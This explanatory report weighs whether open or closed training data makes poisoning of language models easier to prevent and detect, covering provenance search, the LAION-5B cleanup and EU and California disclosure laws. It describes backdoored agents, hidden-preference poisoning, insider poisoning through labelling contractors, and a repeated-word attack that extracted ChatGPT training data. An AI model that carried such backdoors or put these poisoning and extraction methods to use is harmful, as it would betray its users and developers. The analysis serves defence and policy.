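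OLMoTrace uses the sorted list to find the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the most or rarest words, about 23 for an answer of average length. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely their wording matches the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average and needs no GPU.

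Ai2's *Going beyond open data* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff in its answers, although the data from its main training stage ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from the later training that turned the model into an assistant. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the corresponding data for the 32-billion-parameter model.

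In that case the developer was inspecting its own data, which it could have done without publishing anything. Goodfire, an outside company, has since done a similar inspection using Ai2's published data and training software. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced a decline in a model's safety to individual training examples that labeled one of two answers as better, and then tested changes meant to reduce the decline.

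The same approach could expose some poisoning attacks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, for example, all included the attacker's web address. If a user caught the backdoored agent downloading a program from that address, a search for it should find those documents within seconds, without the million false alarms that scanning the whole corpus would produce. But the search can begin only after the backdoor has been triggered and someone has noticed.

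Exact search also misses anything the attacker has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many unrelated files share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the paper's own method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which seldom include a changed name.

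Some poison shares no words with the behaviour it causes. Searching for "United Kingdom" would not find the Phantom Transfer examples, because their creators removed every answer that mentioned the country. The limit of ten documents per passage can also hide poison. If a phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and 250,000 harmless ones, a random ten will almost certainly include none of the poisoned ones.

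Liu and colleagues stress that even a perfect match does not prove that a document caused the answer. To test that, an investigator would have to train a model without the document, or without the whole group it belongs to, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Repairing datasets and recalling models

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, more than eight months later. LAION (2024) says it first learned of the findings from journalists, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It says it could have acted sooner with earlier notice. Security researchers usually warn the maker of a product before they publish a flaw. That custom works less well for a dataset already copied worldwide, but a warning could at least have let LAION stop new downloads sooner.

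To clean the dataset, LAION obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses from child protection organisations, plus about 3,000 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images and removed 2,236 links. LAION could do this because it had hashed its images in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, in response to research by Carlini and colleagues.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the links to abuse images, because many were probably dead. But the figure covers only images that these organisations already knew about, and an exact hash misses a known image if a website has resized it. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

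Datasets like this one usually come with a public record of every change, but a record of the links to child abuse images would have served as a directory of them. LAION therefore deleted about 65 million entries at once, nearly all of them links to other material that its filters had flagged as risky. People with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete any entries that are no longer there, without learning which links led to abuse images. Someone removing poisoned text could publish an exact list of what they removed, unless the text itself was dangerous to read.

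The models were harder to deal with. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, and Thiel thought others had built thousands of models from version 1.5 alone. At the end of 2023, he knew of none that had been withdrawn. Almost a year later, according to a Partnership on AI case study (2024), offenders in dark web communities still used models based on version 1.5 more than any others to generate child abuse images.

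Removing the illegal images before training would not have been enough to prevent this, because Stable Diffusion had also learned from sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, and could combine the two. Thiel therefore recommended changing the kinds of material in such datasets, as well as deleting particular links.

Leaked keys were much easier to fix. Truffle Security could not realistically contact about 12,000 website owners, so it went to the companies that had issued the most keys and helped them cancel or replace several thousand. Cancelling a key makes it useless in every copy of Common Crawl and in any model that has memorised it, whereas nobody can cancel a poisoned document this way once a model has learned from it.

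### Why a model is harder to check than software

In their October 2026 review, Zingg and colleagues base their doubts about the "many eyes" principle on four differences between open-source software and a fully open language model.

A user can often rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result is identical to the distributed version. Outsiders have no practical way to show that a large language model's published weights were produced from its published data, although Open-1B's developers have made this possible for a small model.

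The link between data and model is often weaker still. The title of Leon's article refers to DeepSeek's training data, but the scan covered a Common Crawl archive, and the article does not show that DeepSeek trained on it. Even a fully open model may be trained on text from another model whose training data is secret, and it can pick up hidden preferences from that text.

A large model is usually harder to repair than a program. Repairing a program usually takes a few changed lines, which an automatic update can deliver to every user. Retraining a large model is expensive, and cheaper methods may hide a fault instead of removing it. People who run a model on their own computers may never hear of the corrected version, or may have modified the old one so much that the correction can't be applied. If the user in the forum debate whose model adds advertisements to every reply had the training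 data, they could delete the offending examples but would still have to pay to train the model again.

A flaw in a program mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. But someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack on others has good reason to keep the faulty version. This difference matters less for poisoning. If a backdoor makes an agent upload its user's passwords, the user will want a corrected version.

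Programmers write code for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and the training data is too large to examine in enough depth. Zingg and colleagues add that this opacity also hinders attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what their poisoned data will do.

They conclude that publishing data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". They are less sure about publishing the pipeline. Attackers could study its filters, but outsiders could also check whether the code that loads the data selects or orders it suspiciously.

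Zingg and colleagues base their conclusion on studies of how little poison an attacker needs and how well the attacker can hide it. They did not plant poison in a corpus and ask auditors to find it. Their conclusion still fits the evidence on searches without a lead. No reader detected Phantom Transfer, and the successful audits all had a list, a login test or an obvious kind of image to guide them.

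The argument is less convincing as a judgment about openness in general. Their own review cites detectors that use a model's weights and have worked against some poisoning attacks, though they often fail when the attack has no trigger. They also say that open data can speed up incident response, which is where exact search is most useful. The concern about patching may be too pessimistic for simple backdoors that someone has already identified. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated one from Pythia by training the model on the correct behaviour. To do this, they needed to know what the backdoor did, which a search of published data might help an investigator work out.

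The comparison may also overstate how much openness improves software security. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source programs in the number or severity of security flaws, and note that serious bugs in open code have gone unnoticed for years.

They expect their assessment to change as the technology does. They think open data would become significantly more valuable to users if someone developed a much better way to scan training data for backdoors, or if attested training became practical for the largest models. Neither advance would make a poisoned model easier to repair or make anyone stop using one.

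## Whether keeping a dataset closed removes the risk

The case against openness assumes that closed data would be more secure. To test this, suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, train on the same crawl with the same filters, so their corpora are identical: a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. Alder publishes its corpus, while Birch keeps its copy secret. The companies have equal budgets and take equal care, so any difference in risk comes from publication.

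### What publication alone changes

At first there is no difference. The attacker planted the documents before either company collected them, and both models learn the same backdoor.

The companies face different risks when they collect data for their next models. The attacker can search Alder's corpus to see which planted pages got in. With Birch, the attacker can only try the trigger on the finished model, which shows whether the attack worked but not which pages were responsible.

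This feedback may be the biggest advantage that publication gives a poisoner. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who posts comments blindly needs about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into a corpus. With Alder's published text, the attacker could instead target pages whose visitor comments already appear there, since those pages have passed every stage of collection and filtering once. Planted comments made pages only slightly less likely to pass the filters, so about 330 attempts might be enough if Alder collected and filtered those pages in the same way again. Nobody has tried this, and the real number would be higher because many sites require an account and Alder would not reuse every page.

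Keeping its dataset closed protects Birch from only part of the risk. Developers filter the same crawls in similar ways, so a page that got into Alder's corpus has a better than average chance of getting into Birch's. An attacker can therefore study Alder's data to attack Birch. For evasion attacks, a surrogate model trained on similar data often works nearly as well as one trained on Birch's own.

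Publication also affects how far the poison spreads. Other developers may reuse Alder's corpus, including the poison, but they can't reuse Birch's. However, Birch's model can still pass hidden preferences to models that developers train on its output. A backdoor would probably spread less easily this way, because Birch's model behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger.

Publishing the dataset lets outsiders look for manipulation alongside Alder's own staff. Outsiders would be most useful after Alder's model misbehaved, when anyone could search the training data for the cause. Birch's dataset is closed, so a user of its model would have to persuade Birch to look.

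Publishing the dataset also makes it harder for a developer to plant a backdoor in its own model. Alder would have to hide the backdoor in documents that anyone can read, or train on unpublished data. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters much when detection is so unlikely. Even if someone found the poisoned documents, Alder could blame strangers on the web, and that would be hard to disprove.

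### Insiders, contractors and leaks

Keeping a dataset closed does not protect it against an attacker who works for the developer. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned examples to the data for a model's later training so that the model writes code with security flaws. The engineer has to get past code reviews, data audits and tests of the finished model, but can already read the closed dataset and may be able to add data after the filters have run.

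Labelling contractors have less access, but developers hire them to write example conversations and rate a model's answers, which are a small but important part of the data. By Souly and colleagues' formula, about 23 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 would give a backdoor a 60% success rate. A contractor who wrote 1,000 of the examples could poison that many and write the rest honestly.

Contractors who only rate answers have less influence. Planting a backdoor through ratings required corrupting about 5% of them, so a single dishonest rater among hundreds would probably achieve little. These figures come from experiments, not from known sabotage. The developer can also catch a dishonest contractor more easily than outsiders can, because it knows who wrote each example and can compare one person's work with everyone else's.

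A closed corpus can also leak through the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while, the model sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified by finding the same text in a large collection of public web data.

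OpenAI soon began blocking such prompts, but the memorised text remained in the model. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues still cited research on extraction from closed models and called it naive to assume that unpublished training data stays hidden.

A few leaked passages can seriously harm the people whose private messages or addresses they contain, but they are much less useful to a poisoner. Ten thousand passages are a tiny part of a corpus of billions of documents, and they are the ones the model happened to memorise, so they reveal little about which pages the filters accept. Keeping a dataset closed therefore hides the corpus as a whole better than it hides any particular document.

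Outsiders can also use what a model leaks to inspect its training data. DFRLab did so when it prompted Llama to continue a Russian propaganda article. Another method, membership inference, tests whether a model's behaviour suggests that a text was in its training data. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting suggest that people could use such methods to prove that a company trained on their data without permission. But Zingg and colleagues report that membership inference is generally weak against large general-purpose models, so it can't replace access to the data.

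### What a closed developer can do better

Birch can hide its filters better than Alder, whose published corpus shows which pages got through. This matters because, according to Zingg and colleagues, filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights.

Birch can also license material that strangers can't edit, such as a textbook publisher's archive. Zingg and colleagues report that high-quality proprietary data improves models, but that its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it. A developer that insists on publishing all its training data may therefore have to rely more on the open web, where poisoning is easiest. Licensed material can still be poisoned. A newspaper's archive may include readers' comments, and the newspaper's staff could alter articles.

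Access controls are a weaker argument for secrecy, because a developer can restrict who changes the data just as strictly while letting everyone read it, as the Metropolitan Museum does with its collection data.

Large closed developers may also have more money for checking. They can afford to have a language model judge every document and to pay specialists to investigate what it flags. Alder could do the same with the same budget, but a company might spend more on cleaning a corpus that its competitors can't copy. Outsiders would be unable to verify that it had done so.

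### Partial release

A developer can also release only some information about its data. The table compares what attackers and inspectors would gain from each option.

| What the developer releases | What attackers gain | What inspectors gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data, but not the filters | Training data for surrogates, pages worth targeting and clues about the filters | A full search, but no check of the code that selected and ordered the data |
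| Data, after a delay | The same, but older | A full search, perhaps after people have stopped using the model |
| Data, to auditors under confidentiality | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | A full search by a few people |
| A hash of every document | Confirmation that an exact text got in | The same confirmation, for texts they already suspect |
| One hash for the whole corpus | Nothing | A way to check that data released later is unchanged |
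| A public summary | The names of the main sources | A rough idea of which sources to check |

Some developers already publish their data but not their pipeline. Zingg and colleagues list Zyphra's Zamba2 and the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION as examples. Spain's ALIA has a public pipeline but closed data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that such a model may be the best choice for some uses, but it looks like a poor compromise for preventing and detecting poisoning, because attackers can test their pages against the public filters and outsiders can't search the corpus for pages that got through.

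Delaying the release seems unlikely to help, because the data would probably lose its value to inspectors faster than to attackers. A website that passed the filters last year will probably pass them again, while the model trained on last year's data may already have been replaced. Publishing the corpus before training would be more useful to inspectors, since the developer could remove anything they found before it affected a model.

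Publishing a hash of each document can help attackers more than inspectors. An attacker who knows the exact text of a planted page can hash it and check whether it is on the list, while an inspector must first find an exact copy of a suspicious page elsewhere. A single hash of the whole corpus doesn't let attackers check for individual pages. If the developer publishes it before training and releases the data later, outsiders can confirm that nobody changed the data in between.

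Confidential access is the only option in the table that allows a full search without helping attackers. Zingg and colleagues mention one form of it, government audits under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors could group documents by shared strings, or search the corpus when users report a strange answer. But fewer people could examine the corpus than if it were public, and the auditors would still have to trust that the developer had trained the model on the data they were shown.

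### What disclosure laws require

The EU and California now require public summaries of training data. The EU's AI Act has required them for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish them for older models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Models released under open-source licences are not exempt.

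The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they can report the amount of each type of data in very broad ranges. They need to disclose little about licensed data, and they have to name other private third-party datasets only if these are already publicly known. The Commission says it made these concessions to protect trade secrets. It lists copyright, privacy, non-discrimination, research and competition among the purposes of the summaries, but not protection against poisoning.

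Such a summary could still help someone investigating an attack. If a developer scraped as many domains as Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covered, the top 10% would be 3.3 million domains. A site with tens of thousands of propaganda articles would probably be among them, but a hobbyist's page about bicycle brakes might not. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary, and the Commission does not mention security researchers.

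Many summaries contain less than the template requires, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found only 39 by early August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether a model could have learned from a page that was poisoned for only a week.

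AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The following grades show the range.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
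|---|---|---|
| Pleias's Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Developers that publish most or all of their data tend to get the best grades for their summaries, so the summaries are least informative about the datasets that outsiders can't otherwise inspect.

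This may change now that the EU's AI Office can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, including to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office will not check whether a developer used a particular document. However, an employee could report a false summary through the office's new confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, which is described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

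California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The summary must cover 12 points, including the data's sources or owners, when it was collected, whether the developer cleaned it and why, and whether any of it was synthetic. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset. According to the Californian law firm ECJ, legislators changed this because they recognised that too much detail could let competitors work out exactly which data a model used.

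The AI company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

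Appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments at a hearing on November 18 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the law remains in force. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, and neither it nor the EU template specifically requires developers to say whether they have looked for poisoned data.

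### Full release, limits or case by case

Much of the public dispute over closed data is about commercial secrecy and public access to information, not security. xAI wants to protect its trade secrets, while the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control access to information about their AI systems, and that disclosure would help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither shows whether open or closed data makes poisoning harder.

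Hintersdorf and colleagues address security mainly for published models. They expect open models to be at greater risk than closed ones because attackers can study them, but they "firmly believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks", partly because a wider community can find and fix weaknesses together. Their argument is stronger for weaknesses that people can find by testing a model than for hidden poison, which outside readers have little chance of recognising.

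The best security argument for limiting release is that attackers can use a published corpus immediately, while inspectors are still waiting for better detectors. This argument has some force for a single developer but is weaker as a general policy, because attackers could still study several large public corpora already built from the same crawls.

Zingg and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and judging weights, data and pipeline separately. They would consider how far the user trusts the developer, what the model is for, the legal risks and whether the user has the skills to inspect them. A government agency with its own security staff could use a searchable corpus to investigate an incident. A small business without such staff would gain less, unless someone else did the searching. This approach fits the mixed evidence, but it offers little guidance to a developer who has to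 choose one release policy for all its users.

### Small medical and malware datasets

The balance is different for a small medical dataset from a single hospital. Strangers can't add to it, so a poisoner would need access to the hospital's systems or help from its staff. It is also small enough for people to read in full. One person could review 10,000 records in about eight working weeks at two minutes each. A few qualified auditors could therefore provide much of the scrutiny that publication is supposed to bring.

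Publishing the records would also expose patients. Even if the records stay secret, a model trained on them can reveal information about the people in them. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe an attacker who tests whether a hospital's cancer model was trained on a particular person's data. If it was, the attacker learns that the person was a patient there and has or had cancer. Such tests are easier when the model's weights are public. Confidential access to the data, and perhaps to the model, therefore makes more sense for these records than full release.

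Malware collections are unusual because criminals write the samples. Keeping a collection secret does not stop them from sending manipulated files to the people who maintain it. Secrecy does make it harder for them to practise against a detector trained on exactly that collection, although the experiments with EMBER suggest that techniques practised this way often fail against commercial products.

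Old malware samples soon lose their value to defenders, but attackers in McFadden and colleagues' tests did just as well with apps from a different year. Delaying publication would therefore not stop attackers from training a useful surrogate. Its main benefit would be to avoid telling a malware writer that someone has already caught their new program.

Security companies can share new samples among themselves in the meantime. The McAfee researcher who reported the altered ransomware files on VirusTotal needed access to the shared collection, which did not have to be public.
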